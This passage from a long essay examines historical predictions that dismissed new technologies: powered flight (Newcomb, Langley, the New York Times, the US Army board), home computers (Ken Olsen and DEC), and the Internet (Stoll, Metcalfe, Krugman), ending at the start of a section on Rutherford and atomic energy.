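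None of this was the great discovery Newcomb had said was needed. The Flyer was made of wood, cloth and wire, and the new knowledge in it came from careful measurement and practice. The petrol engine was a known form of force that Newcomb overlooked. His defenders could call it the new agency his rule required, since he considered only steam and electricity, but cars already ran on petrol, and the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont had won a prize in Paris in 1901 with a petrol-driven airship.

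Success was not obvious to the Wright brothers either. Wilbur later confessed that in 1901, after a discouraging season, he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, though he still went back to measuring wings.

### Langley's failures and the *New York Times*

Langley was the best-known American working on flight, and in 1896 his steam-driven models had flown about three-quarters of a mile. The War Department supported his full-sized machine. On 7 October 1903 a catapult on the Potomac launched it with his assistant Charles Manly aboard, and it went straight into the river. A second attempt on 8 December also failed.

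The New York Times ran *Flying Machine Fiasco* (1903) on its front page the day after the first trial, and its famous editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, the next day, 9 October. The editorial made fun of Manly's cork jacket, then argued from evolution that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flier, and one with no wings ten thousand. It added that birds help the process by trying to fly, whereas a machine is passive matter. Mathematicians and mechanics might therefore produce a working aeroplane in "from one million to ten million years".

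On the day the editorial appeared, Orville Wright wrote in his diary that the brothers had started assembling the Flyer. They flew 69 days later. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019) takes its title from the difference between those 69 days and a million years.

The figure was a joke and shouldn't be scored as a forecast. The opinion behind it was serious, though, since the writer ended by suggesting that people could put their effort to more profitable use. The reasoning is much weaker than Newcomb's, because evolution has no plan and works through generations of animals, while an engineer can test and discard a wing in an afternoon. The editorial's better argument was that workshops could not make parts as exactly as the mathematics required, and that a flying machine might tolerate very little error.

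On 10 December, a week before the Wrights flew at Kitty Hawk, the paper said it hoped Langley would stop wasting his time. It argued that an aeroplane with a normal margin of safety would be too heavy to fly.

Chanute blamed Langley's failures on the launching gear and wrote that they did not show the machine to be worthless, although he expected it to be very frail. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine comment from the time, regretted the newspapers' ridicule more than the crash itself. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* reports that the manufacturer Glenn Curtiss redesigned the machine years later, and that even then it barely flew. The critics were probably right about Langley's aeroplane, but they were wrong to treat one bad design as evidence about all aeroplanes.

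### What Kelvin and Melville wrote

Lists of failed predictions usually quote the physicist Lord Kelvin as saying in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* marks the line as a misquotation with no known authentic source, though MacTutor, a university website on the history of mathematics, still prints it. Kelvin's real opinion was similar. On 8 December 1896 he wrote to Baden Baden-Powell, who was trying to revive Britain's Aeronautical Society, that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He expected no good results from the trials then under way and did not care to join the society.

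The letter politely declines an invitation. It shows what a great physicist believed, but Kelvin gave no reasons for his belief. Twelve years later, the society he had declined to join awarded the Wrights its gold medal, as *The Aeronautical Journal* (1909) records.

Rear-Admiral George Melville, the US Navy's chief engineer, dismissed aircraft in the *North American Review* of December 1901. According to Great Aviation Quotes, he wrote that inventors' efforts had achieved less in flight than in almost any other field. He saw no basis for the "ardent hopes and positive statements" about using dirigible balloons or flying machines for commercial transport or as weapons. He was doubting their usefulness, including that of the airships Newcomb preferred. Both kinds of aircraft were dropping bombs by the mid-1910s.

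### Why disbelief outlasted the flight

Only five people besides the Wrights saw the flights of 17 December 1903. The next spring the brothers moved their trials to Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture near Dayton, and invited the local newspapers to watch. About a dozen reporters came, but there was almost no wind, the engine misfired, and the machine slid off the end of its track without rising. Those who returned the next day saw a glide of sixty feet.

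After that the press lost interest. In *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, Fred Kelly recounts asking a former city editor in Dayton why his paper had ignored tram passengers who reported seeing the flights. "We just didn't believe it," the editor told him. Others confused aeroplanes with airships and assumed that Santos-Dumont had already done better. The first eyewitness account of a circular flight came from Amos Root, a dealer in beekeeping supplies, who published it in his own magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. He offered *Scientific American* a report for free, but the editor did not use it.

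Kelly thought that Newcomb deserved part of the blame. Few of the public read the essay, but editors did, and an editor who believed flight was impossible would not print that it had happened. At least one newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, included the scaling law. Newcomb's influence is plausible but hard to measure, because editors had also just seen Langley fail.

Historians disagree about how far the brothers' secrecy was responsible. Kelly, their authorised biographer, rejected the idea because they flew in an open field beside a road and a tram line. They did not hide, as he said, but they asked the reporters of 1904 to take no pictures, and in letters to enquirers Wilbur and Orville Wright refused all requests for photographs and withheld the details of the machine. They stopped flying in October 1905, when crowds began to gather, and did not start again until May 1908.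 Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, called it "a perfect marvel" that they had stayed out of the newspapers for so long. They held back the evidence most likely to convince a sceptic because they had no patent until 1906 and wanted to sell the invention before anyone copied it.

### The Army board's replies

The best-documented refusals came from the US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification. Dayton History Books' *The Wright Brothers* reprints the correspondence. On 18 January 1905 the Wrights wrote to their congressman that they had made 105 flights in 1904, two of them lasting five minutes, and offered the government machines at a contract price. The board replied that it could not fund experiments, although the Wrights had not asked for funding, and that their machine "has not yet been brought to the stage of practical operation". Wright (1905), in *Wilbur Wright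 to Octave Chanute*, took the reply as "a flat turndown".

Chanute persuaded the Wrights to try again. On 9 October 1905, four days after the 24-mile flight, they offered a machine that the Army would accept only after it had flown at least 25 miles in trials. The board sent the same paragraph about funding and asked for drawings so it could decide whether the machine was practicable. The Wrights asked what performance the board required and offered proof of their ability "whenever desired". On 24 October the board decided to set no requirements and take no further action until someone produced a machine that could demonstrably fly level and carry an operator.

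Taken by itself, that condition was reasonable. The board received many proposals from inventors, nearly all of them worthless, and congressmen had recently mocked the War Department over Langley. One joked that the only thing Langley had ever made fly was government money. A low base rate justifies scepticism towards an unread letter, but not ignoring its contents. This letter offered a test at the seller's expense, and the board never sent anyone to Dayton.

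Checking would have been easy. That December a member of the French Aero Club cabled his nephew in Ohio, Henry Weaver Jr., and asked him to investigate. Weaver forwarded the message to his father, who went to Dayton, where Orville introduced him to a banker's family and several farmers who had seen the flights. He left convinced that the Wrights had flown, though most of the club's members in Paris did not believe his report.

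The Wrights' terms also made a sale harder. The British War Office wanted its attaché to see a flight before it agreed to anything. The brothers refused to fly for a buyer who had not first signed a contract, even though the buyer would owe nothing if the machine failed. Both positions were reasonable, but together they delayed a sale for years.

The deadlock ended in 1908. The Army's contract promised $25,000 for a machine that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour and stay in the air for an hour under full control (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Army's Specification No. 486*). In May, when the Wrights returned to Kitty Hawk to practise, reporters hid in the woods for four days and watched them fly. One sent an article to a leading magazine, whose editor returned it because it did "not seem to qualify either as fact or fiction". Wilbur then flew in France, and in September Orville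 flew before a crowd of fewer than a thousand at Fort Myer, near Washington. After that, hardly anyone denied that aeroplanes worked.

Newcomb had written about long distances, so the Wrights' flights of a few hundred feet at Kitty Hawk did not strictly refute him. Their 24-mile flight in 1905 arguably did, and in 1911 Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's proof.

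By then critics had turned to doubting that aeroplanes would have much practical use. Chanute, who had helped the Wrights and believed in them, told a scientific meeting two weeks after the first flight that aeroplanes would serve for sport but not as commercial carriers, citing the cube-and-square law. He saw that higher speeds would reduce the wing area needed, but did not expect the gain to be large enough for heavy loads. In 1909 the journal *Engineering News*, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Don't Let Your Money Fly Away*, warned investors that aircraft would never do the everyday work of carrying freight and passengers, and that in war they would be ideal targets for bullets from the ground.

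## The home computer and Digital Equipment Corporation

By the 1970s few people doubted that computers worked or that organisations needed them, but it was unclear whether ordinary people would want one of their own. The best-known wrong prediction is attributed to Ken Olsen, who co-founded Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1957 and ran it until 1992. He supposedly told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977: "There is no reason for any individual to have a computer in their home."

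DEC made minicomputers, which a laboratory or an office department could afford but an individual usually could not. Several people shared one through terminals, which had a keyboard and a screen or printer but did no computing. In this arrangement, called time-sharing, the machine switched between users so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. By 1984 DEC had sales of more than $4 billion a year and was the second-largest computer maker, after IBM.

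### Where the quotation comes from

No 1977 record of the remark has turned up. Shapiro, the quotations editor, looked for one in *Time* and elsewhere, then asked other researchers for help. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, replied that *The Experts Speak* popularized the line in 1984. The book misspelled Olsen's name, and its footnote cited a 1982 interview with David Ahl, a former DEC employee who had founded the magazine *Creative Computing*. In a second post with the same title, O'Toole (2017) thanked a correspondent for finding more citations, which also came from Ahl's magazine.

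Ahl's own article in *Digital* (1984) gives a different date and setting, a meeting of DEC's operations committee in May 1974. Olsen said there that he could not see why a person would want his own computer when he could easily use a PDP-10, one of DEC's powerful time-sharing machines. The article does not mention homes or a speech in Boston. Seven months after Ahl's article, a magazine serial of the book *Fire in the Valley*, relying on Ahl's memory of a committee meeting, reported that Olsen had rejected the idea of a computer in the home. Olsen may have said similar things in 1974 and 1977. But all three versions depend on Ahl's memory, and the setting could have changed from a private meeting to a public speech as he retold the story.

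Olsen explained the quotation in January 2000 to Edgar Schein, who was writing a history of DEC. He called the quotation ridiculous, because DEC had been making personal computers and he had kept machines at home almost from the start. His wife had played Scrabble on time-sharing computers. He said he had been mocking the popular idea that a computer would run every detail of people's lives. Someone who took food from the refrigerator at night, he said, would not want to report it to a computer that was planning the coming meals. In 2004, the fact-checking website Snopes accepted this account and the 1977 date.

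Olsen's explanation fits an audience of futurists. But he gave it 23 years after the supposed speech, when the quotation had long been an embarrassment, and it does not explain what he reportedly said in 1974. The Scrabble games even fit Ahl's version, since the player was at home using a shared machine instead of her own.

The line about a world market for five computers is just as poorly sourced. It is attributed to Thomas Watson Sr., who ran IBM in 1943, when he supposedly said it, but the IEEE Computer Society's biography of him marks it "probably apocryphal." According to *From The Archives* (2011), Watson Sr. later told shareholders that IBM had received ten orders for its 701 computer within two days of a confidential announcement. IBM had designed the 701 for the Defense Department and its suppliers, so even an exact count of its buyers would have been weak evidence of demand for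 cheaper machines.

### The prototypes of 1974 and 1977

DEC had considered computers for the home well before Olsen's supposed speech. In 1969 the computer designer Gordon Bell listed possible home uses for computers in a company memo. In May 1974, eight months before the Altair kit computer started a hobbyist market, DEC's operations committee saw two prototypes of a personal computer. One was a PDP-8 minicomputer fitted into a terminal's case.

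Accounts differ about who was responsible. Ahl credits Dick Clayton's advanced development group, while *Fire in the Valley* describes Ahl presenting the plan. A commenter on Hacker News, citing a company history, says Tom Stockebrand led the PDP-8 project. Ahl writes that the committee was divided and left the decision to Olsen, who rejected the project.

Olsen's argument was reasonable in 1974. Telephone calls were cheap, so anyone with a terminal could use a computer far more powerful than any they could buy. However, people shared computers mainly because processors were expensive. Once a processor cost less than the terminal attached to it, sharing one among dozens of users saved very little. Olsen compared a new product with the best alternative of the day, as Preece had done with the telephone and messenger boys, and both comparisons went out of date.

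DEC also had a commercial reason to refuse. In a 2026 post quoted on Hacker News, the writer Cameron Kaiser says managers warned Olsen that a personal computer would cut into sales of existing products. The post is weak evidence of the warning because it was written half a century later, but the danger was real. A customer with a computer on every desk would have less need for a shared one.

About three years later, around the time Apple announced its personal computer, another group at DEC built one, and DEC rejected that too. One of the 1974 designs seems to have survived at DEC. Ahl noticed an "uncanny resemblance" between it and the DECmate II, a word processor and general-purpose computer that DEC was selling for about $4,500 in 1984.

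### Olsen's forecast about business

The success of the IBM PC, launched in August 1981, persuaded Olsen to enter the market, and DEC brought out three personal computers. He still expected the minicomputer to win. In 1983 *Business Week* reportedly quoted him as saying that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business". He argued that the minicomputer was more important than ever because users wanted to share files and have more than one person on the system.

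O'Toole found this passage through a Google Books search, which shows only a few lines, and warned that he had not checked it against the printed magazine. It is probably genuine, since it mentions DEC's strategy and repeats Olsen's usual argument. It also dates from the time of the forecast, unlike the more famous quotation.

This forecast failed much faster than the one about homes. Ahl cites an estimate that by early 1984 IBM was outselling DEC in personal computers by more than ten to one. *Confused customers, capital cuts confound computers*, a newspaper report from July 1985, said that more powerful personal computers were eroding the minicomputer market. Data General, one of DEC's main rivals, was cutting 1,300 jobs.

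Olsen was right that office workers needed to share files, and early personal computers were bad at it. But he wrongly assumed that workers therefore had to share a processor. Local networks let each worker keep a separate computer and store shared files on another machine.

He also underrated what one person could do with a computer. Spreadsheet programs, which appeared in 1979, recalculated a whole table of figures whenever the user changed one. They worked best on a machine that responded immediately and had no other users to slow it down. Word processing benefited in the same way, and DEC knew its value. OSnews' *DECmate II* recounts that the company had turned the PDP-8 into a desktop word processor several years before 1982.

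Olsen's scepticism explains only part of DEC's failure in this market. The company sold 69,000 personal computers in the first nine months of 1983, when the whole industry was selling nearly seven million a year. Olsen expected the Professional, which cost at least $8,500, to be the big seller, but it came out with very little software. DEC sold its three models through different kinds of shop, but advertised them together without telling customers where to find them. Ahl's former colleagues complained mostly about marketing.

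### Unused computers and the slump of 1984 and 1985

Olsen's view of computers in the home was better founded. The trade magazine *Infosystems* quoted him in 1982 as saying that home computers were "in closets unused", according to another search result in the same discussion of the quotation.

The Census Bureau conducted the first national survey two years later, in October 1984, when 8.2% of American households had a computer (Kominski 1988, *Computer Use in the United States*). About 15 million adults lived with one, but only 53% of them used it, so about one American adult in twenty used a computer at home. Nearly a quarter of employed adults used one at work.

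Children were keener than adults to use a home computer. About 74% of those who had one used it, on average about three days a week. Of these children, 78% played video games, 71% were learning how to use the machine and 35% did schoolwork on it. Adults had not found many more uses for it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* reports that 59% of the adults who used a home computer in 1984 said they were learning how to use it, so many families had apparently bought one to find out what they could do with it.

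Manufacturers had expected much more. Abort Retry Fail's *The Coming Crisis in Home Computers* describes a price war with Commodore in which Texas Instruments cut the price of its home computer from $400 in the autumn of 1982 to under $100 by June 1983. Texas Instruments later discontinued the line. The toy maker Coleco gave up its Adam computer in January 1985 after heavy losses, and its share price rose (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

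Sales of personal computers of all kinds grew by 107% in 1983 but only 11% in 1984, and Time reported that most of the 1984 growth came from offices. The industry had hoped that the home computer would become as common as the television, but according to Time, companies were struggling to find uses that would make it essential, and most families still kept grocery lists on paper.

Taken literally, the sentence attributed to Olsen was already false in 1977, because hobbyists were buying computers for their homes. As a forecast about ordinary families, it would have looked sound in 1985. A company that stayed out of the home market until then would have avoided the losses that drove out Texas Instruments and Coleco, but it would also have had no experience of the market when demand arrived.

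### How computers reached half of American homes

*Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States* (Newburger, 2001) gives the later figures from the same survey. The Census Bureau did not ask about the Internet before 1997.

| Year | Households with a computer | Households using the Internet at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% | – |
| 1989 | 15.0% | – |
| 1993 | 22.8% | – |
| 1997 | 36.6% | 18.0% |
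| 1998 | 42.1% | 26.2% |
| 2000 | 51.0% | 41.5% |

Few households owned a computer before 1984. Kominski found that about 70% of the households with a computer in 1984 had obtained it that year or the year before, so only about 2.5% of all households had one from 1982 or earlier. This figure leaves out machines that families had already thrown away, but it suggests that home computers were rare throughout the late 1970s.

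Cheaper chips made the change possible. According to Kominski, the Univac I of 1951 carried out about 2,000 instructions a second, while typical large computers of the late 1980s could often carry out more than 20 million. The same advances made a modest computer affordable for a family. The Apple II cost about $1,300 in 1977, without a screen.

A low price was not enough to make home computers common, however. The Texas Instruments machine cost less than $100 in 1983, but home computer ownership was still below 10% a year later. Home computers spread fastest in the late 1990s, when they cost far more. The average price was $1,450 in 1997 and about $950 in 2001 (Associated Press, 2001). These machines could do many more useful things than the cheap models of 1983.

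Office software supplied some of those uses. In late 1984, Radio Shack began selling a $1,200 computer that ran Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet for the IBM PC. *Computers in 1985*, a hobbyist's history, calls it the first mass-market PC and credits such machines with making the PC practical at home. People who had learned a program at work could now run it at home in the evening, and children could write essays on the same machine. Still, ownership rose by only about 1.4 percentage points a year between 1984 and 1989, and The Wall Street Journal's *Proportion of Households with Computers Hits 15%* (1991) reported that many owners spent much of their computer time on video games.

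Between 1997 and 2000, ownership rose by about five percentage points a year. Falling prices contributed, but the Internet was probably the main new attraction. In 1997 fewer than half of the households with a computer had anyone using the Internet at home, and by 2000 more than four in five did. Income still mattered a great deal. In 2000, 88% of families earning $75,000 or more had a computer, compared with 28% of those earning less than $25,000. Many of the families online were using a telephone line to reach distant, more powerful machines, as Olsen had recommended in 1974, but they did so from their own computers.

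## The Internet and its critics of the 1990s

The Internet had prominent critics just as it was becoming a business. In 1995 the US government gave up ownership of the network's main long-distance lines, which cleared the way for commercial use. Netscape, the maker of the leading Web browser, went public the same year at $28 a share, and trading opened at $70.

In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote that the Internet would not displace newspapers, shops or teachers. That December the network engineer Robert Metcalfe predicted that it would collapse in 1996. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman forecast that its economic effect would be no greater than the fax machine's. All three knew that the Internet worked. Stoll mainly doubted that people would want what it offered, Metcalfe doubted that its operators could keep it running, and Krugman doubted that it would add much to the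 economy.

### Stoll's article, claim by claim

Stoll had been online for two decades and had written a well-known book, *The Cuckoo's Egg*. *Newsweek* ran his article under the headline "The Internet? Bah!" a few days before his next book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, came out. The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (2018) points out that he therefore had a book to sell.

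Stoll's article is milder than its reputation. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* introduces it as a prediction that the Internet would die after 1996, and quotes Stoll as claiming that hardware and software would "top out in the mid-90s". Neither statement appears in the article's full text, which The Hustle reprints below its introduction. Stoll made several separate claims in attacking enthusiasts who promised electronic town meetings, multimedia classrooms and the end of shops.

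| Stoll's claim | By 2005 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People will not soon buy books and newspapers over the Internet | Wrong | Wrong |
| Online shopping lacks secure payment and salespeople, so it will not amount to much | Wrong, but online sales were under 3% of US retail | Wrong: nearly 18% |
| Shops will not become obsolete | Right | Right |
| No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
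| No CD-ROM can take the place of a competent teacher | Right | Right |
| No computer network will change how government works | Partly wrong | Partly wrong |
| Nobody edits the Internet, so readers can't tell what is worth reading | Partly right | Partly right |

The retail figures come from the US Census Bureau. In FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), the online share of retail sales starts at 0.6% in late 1999 and reaches 2.6% at the end of 2005. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) gives almost 18% for the third quarter of 2026. Stoll was wrong about whether people would shop online. The enthusiasts who expected shops to disappear were also wrong, since more than four-fifths of retail spending still happens offline.

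Stoll's claim about newspapers looked sound in 2005, when most American cities still had a printed daily, but it has held up badly since. *The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) describes print news in the Chicago area as a niche product. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Local News Initiative, 2026) reports that nearly three American newspapers a week closed over the past year, and that 238 counties now have no local source of news. In those counties, Stoll was right that nothing online would replace the newspaper's reporting, though not in the way he meant, since the newspaper itself is gone.

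The grades for the claims about teaching and government are judgements, because no single statistic settles them. Schools everywhere use computers and still employ teachers. Governments now collect taxes and provide many services online, though legislatures work much as they did before. Stoll's evidence on government was that fewer than 30 voters had logged in to read the position papers of a candidate for county executive in New York State. That showed how few people were online at the time, but not how people would use the Internet once they had access.

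Clifford Stoll was most perceptive about the quality of information. He described looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and spending 15 minutes on files that included an eighth-grader's biography and a broken computer game. Search engines soon made the date easy to find, but they did much less about his broader complaint that when anyone can publish without an editor, the result is noise, harassment and anonymous threats. His defenders often quote his line "When most everyone shouts, few listen" as a description of social media.

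*Silicon Snake Oil* was wrong more often. In it Stoll wrote that video on demand would remain a dream and that his telephone would not merge with his computer. He also expected obscurity and the high cost of finding information to keep protecting people's privacy. Unlike the others, this error led him to underrate a danger. Someone who expects a network to stay small and clumsy has little reason to worry about what others could learn through it. He did better on office work. In Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll*, he doubts that working from home will replace offices. Many employees now work at home for part of the week, but offices still exist.

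Stoll later called the article a "howler" and wrote: "Wrong? Yep." He said he had been trying to counter widespread claims that the Internet would solve everyone's problems.

### Metcalfe's collapse

Metcalfe had more technical authority than Stoll. In 1973 he developed Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers within a building, and he later founded the network company 3Com. On 4 December 1995, in his column for the trade magazine *InfoWorld*, he predicted that the Internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". The extracts of the column that Elon University preserves contain three main arguments.

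Metcalfe's most important argument was that the Internet would have too much traffic. He noted that the rush of users after the O. J. Simpson murder verdict had overloaded the network's circuits. Most customers paid a flat fee, so heavier use brought in no extra money. He predicted that providers would be unable to pay for the capacity needed for growth, and that service would get worse until people gave up. He added that this would not be a problem, because there would be no growth anyway.

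He also expected a series of security breaches in early 1996 to drive businesses from the public network to private ones behind firewalls, which block outside traffic. Finally, he argued that the local telephone monopolies had little reason to improve the lines into people's homes. A typical modem carried 28.8 kilobits a second at best, so a one-megabyte picture took nearly five minutes to arrive.

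The overload was real. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimated the traffic on the main American long-distance lines for December of each year.

| Year | Traffic (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.3 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Internet traffic had been doubling every year, then grew about ninetyfold in two years. Young (2010) quotes a 2010 discussion among network engineers in which Odlyzko reported that the surge had surprised the industry. Equipment makers did not yet have the technology to handle it, and local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. Another engineer, John Lee, relayed a former operations director's account that in late 1996 a fault in the switches at the exchange points, where providers handed traffic to one another, was "regularly" bringing down the Internet.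 Data waiting for a busy exit blocked everything queued behind it, including data bound for free exits. Digital Equipment Corporation, which had supplied the switches, donated six more so that engineers could rearrange the exchanges. Traffic jumped 70% in the first quarter of 1997, with the fault fixed.

Metcalfe wrongly assumed that only current customers' fees could pay for expansion. Flat fees don't bring in more money when customers use the network more, but they do when new customers join, as many were doing. Investors who expected this growth to continue also paid for capacity in advance. Investors and suppliers could see unmet demand where the network was congested, though Metcalfe had expected congestion to drive money away. According to Odlyzko, capacity surged in 1997 and 1998.

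Investors then paid for too many lines, although Metcalfe had warned in 1995 that nobody would pay for enough. Many believed that traffic was still doubling every three or four months, although by 1997 it had gone back to doubling about once a year. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had grown at the faster rate from 1994 to 2000, every American user would have been receiving about 5 megabits a second around the clock. Odlyzko found that many experienced engineers knew the claimed growth rate was false but did not say so in public, partly because it helped them win budgets. Telecom shares crashed in 2000, when investors realised that capacity far exceeded demand.

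Unlike most dismissals, his gave a date, so people could check it. At a Web conference in California in April 1997, he offered to eat a cake decorated to look like his column in front of about 1,000 people. The crowd booed, so he put the column itself in a blender with some water and ate the pulp with a spoon. The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015) quotes him calling it the best publicity stunt he ever did.

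Metcalfe's prediction was clearer about the date of the collapse than about what would count as one. He told a mailing list of network operators that he meant a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours in total. In the largest outage of 1996, at the online service AOL in August, they had lost 118 million. He said that the Internet had been lucky and that he stood by his story. Kent England, an engineer on the list, replied that Metcalfe's column had never defined the disaster so precisely, and that with enough users even an ordinary failure would eventually add up to a billion lost hours. Jerry Scharf argued that a real collapse would have to spread from one network to the next, as failures do in an overloaded power grid.

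England also graded the column's ten supporting predictions, judging four correct and a fifth partly correct. He was generous, since he gave Metcalfe credit for predicting that users would drift back to television, despite saying that this seemed untrue. But he agreed that investors had been disappointed, that online commerce had yet to take off and that the telephone companies had not shown they could keep up.

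Metcalfe expected the Internet's collapse to be temporary. In a March 1996 column, reproduced in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory* (Khare, 1996), he repeated the forecast but described himself as optimistic in the long run. He cited a market research firm's projection that the Web would grow from 8 million active users in 1995 to more than 200 million in 2000. He wrote the column partly as a warning to get providers to cooperate more, and some of them agreed that the network was under strain. After Metcalfe ate his column, one operations manager joked that his colleagues could now stop working 20-hour days holding the network together with "spit and duct tape".

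### Krugman and the fax machine

By 1998 the Internet had survived its worst congestion, but Krugman (1998) doubted its value. His article *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, in the technology magazine *Red Herring*, argued that forecasters usually expect too much of technology. In an accompanying box of forecasts, he predicted that the Internet's growth would "slow drastically", and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that its impact on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's.

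Krugman based this prediction on a flaw he saw in Metcalfe's law, named after the same Metcalfe. A network of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Enthusiasts concluded that a network's value grows with the square of its size. Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other".

The objection is sound, but it does not support his forecast. If each person wants to reach only 50 others, however large the network gets, a network of *n* people has 25*n* useful pairs, and that number still doubles when the network does. A network can therefore fall far short of the square law and still become enormously valuable. People also went online to read, search and shop, none of which depends on whether two strangers have anything to say to each other. Traffic growth had slowed the year before he wrote, but traffic kept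 doubling annually until at least 2000.

Krugman's first explanation of the remark was mistaken. In 2013 he told *Business Insider* that it came from a playful piece for the *New York Times Magazine*'s centenary, written as if looking back from 2098. Snopes found that the centenary piece was published in September 1996 and did not contain the passage. Krugman's own web page lists both articles. The *Red Herring* forecasts are not written as fiction, and one of them ends by advising readers to sell bonds. Krugman told Snopes that he must have written the *Red Herring* article quickly and later confused the two. He said he had been trying to be provocative "and got it wrong".

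Krugman predicted in the same box that American productivity, or output per hour of work, would drop sharply in 1998 and that inflation might top 4% in 1999. Econlib (2010) notes that neither happened. Productivity grew faster from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s than in the previous two decades, which counts against his general pessimism about technology.

National productivity figures are weak evidence about the Internet's economic effect, because chips got cheaper, software improved and warehouses adopted new management methods in the same years, and the figures do not separate these effects. Productivity growth slowed after about 2005, just as fast connections were reaching most homes. That slowdown gives Krugman only limited support, since it does not show how slow growth would have been without the Internet. The statistics also largely miss services that people use for free, such as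 search and online maps.

Direct revenue was small at first as well. Coffman and Odlyzko put American spending on Internet connections in 2000 at under $25 billion, compared with about $300 billion for the telephone industry. Krugman's critics often cite the stock market instead. Snopes quotes Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner of *Freakonomics*, who noted in 2014 that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth more than $700 billion. A company's share price reflects expected profits, some of which come at the expense of rivals, so it does not measure economic impact either. The better evidence against Krugman is the range of industries the Internet had already reorganised by 2005, including travel booking, music and share trading. The fax machine had sped up office correspondence but had not changed any of those industries as much.

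### The missing parts

Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman described the Internet of the 1990s fairly accurately but treated its shortcomings as permanent. Stoll could not find the date of a battle online, pay safely or take a computer to the beach. Metcalfe saw slow lines and crowded switches. Krugman saw a tool for exchanging messages, when there was still little to buy online.

Companies were already working on most of these gaps. Netscape added encryption for card payments to its browser in 1995, and the search engine AltaVista opened that December, ten months after Stoll's article. Other gaps mattered less than the critics thought. Metcalfe argued that there would be little Internet commerce without a cheap way to make tiny payments, because each transaction cost 50 cents or more. A shop selling $20 books could afford that cost, though a business selling pages for a few cents each could not.

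In a message that Farber (2018) passed on, the computer scientist David Reed attributed Stoll and Metcalfe's mistaken predictions to the kind of people they were. He saw them as celebrities who played to their readers' intuitions while practising engineers were building the supposedly impossible systems. He advised people to ask whether someone making a prediction about a technology is also inventing that technology. This advice would have helped in 1995, but inventors are often too hopeful about their own work. Telephone companies spent decades trying to sell the videophone, and Coffman and Odlyzko list other network services that experts thought very promising but hardly anyone adopted.

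It is more useful to ask what kind of part a new technology is missing. Search, payment and capacity were engineering problems that many firms expected to profit from solving. Stoll's doubts that the Internet could replace teachers, editors and human company concerned things that faster machines did not supply, and those doubts have proved more accurate.

### Elon University's database of predictions

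The predictions of Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman are famous because they were wrong, so they are weak evidence of what most people expected. A better source is the Early 1990s Predictions Database, which Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates at Elon University in North Carolina compiled in 2003. By Elon University's count, it contains more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995.

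The team spent a month identifying 200 Internet personalities of the period, then eight months searching for their names in books, newspapers and magazines. They recorded every prediction they found, whoever had made it and whether or not it proved right, and ended up with material from nearly 500 publications.

The sample still has biases. People prominent enough to be on a list of Internet personalities mostly built, sold or wrote about the network, and someone who thought it unimportant had little reason to discuss it. The compilers acknowledge that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's Media Lab, are over-represented because both wrote books of predictions. One article can also produce several entries, as Stoll's and Metcalfe's did.

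Nobody appears to have counted what share of the entries were dismissive, or what share proved right. The compilers declined to grade them in 2003 because they thought it was too soon. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database* lists fields for topic, date, publication and the speaker's background, but none for tone or accuracy. More than twenty years later, a researcher could draw a random sample, taking one entry per person, and grade most of it. That would show what share of the recorded predictions about the Internet were dismissive, and how often those were wrong. Estimates for other technologies have to come from studies that grade forecasts across many of them.

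So far the database has mostly attracted readers looking for curiosities. The New Statesman (2016) recommended it at the end of an article that made fun of old predictions about the Internet. One came from Tim Berners-Lee, the Web's inventor, who hoped his daughter would one day find a roll-up colour screen in her cereal packet.

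## Atomic energy, where the dismissed technology was dangerous

Western Union and Digital Equipment Corporation lost business because of their mistakes. In the 1930s leading physicists dismissed atomic energy, a technology that could also destroy cities. The best known of them was Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. On 11 September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine".

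### What Rutherford said

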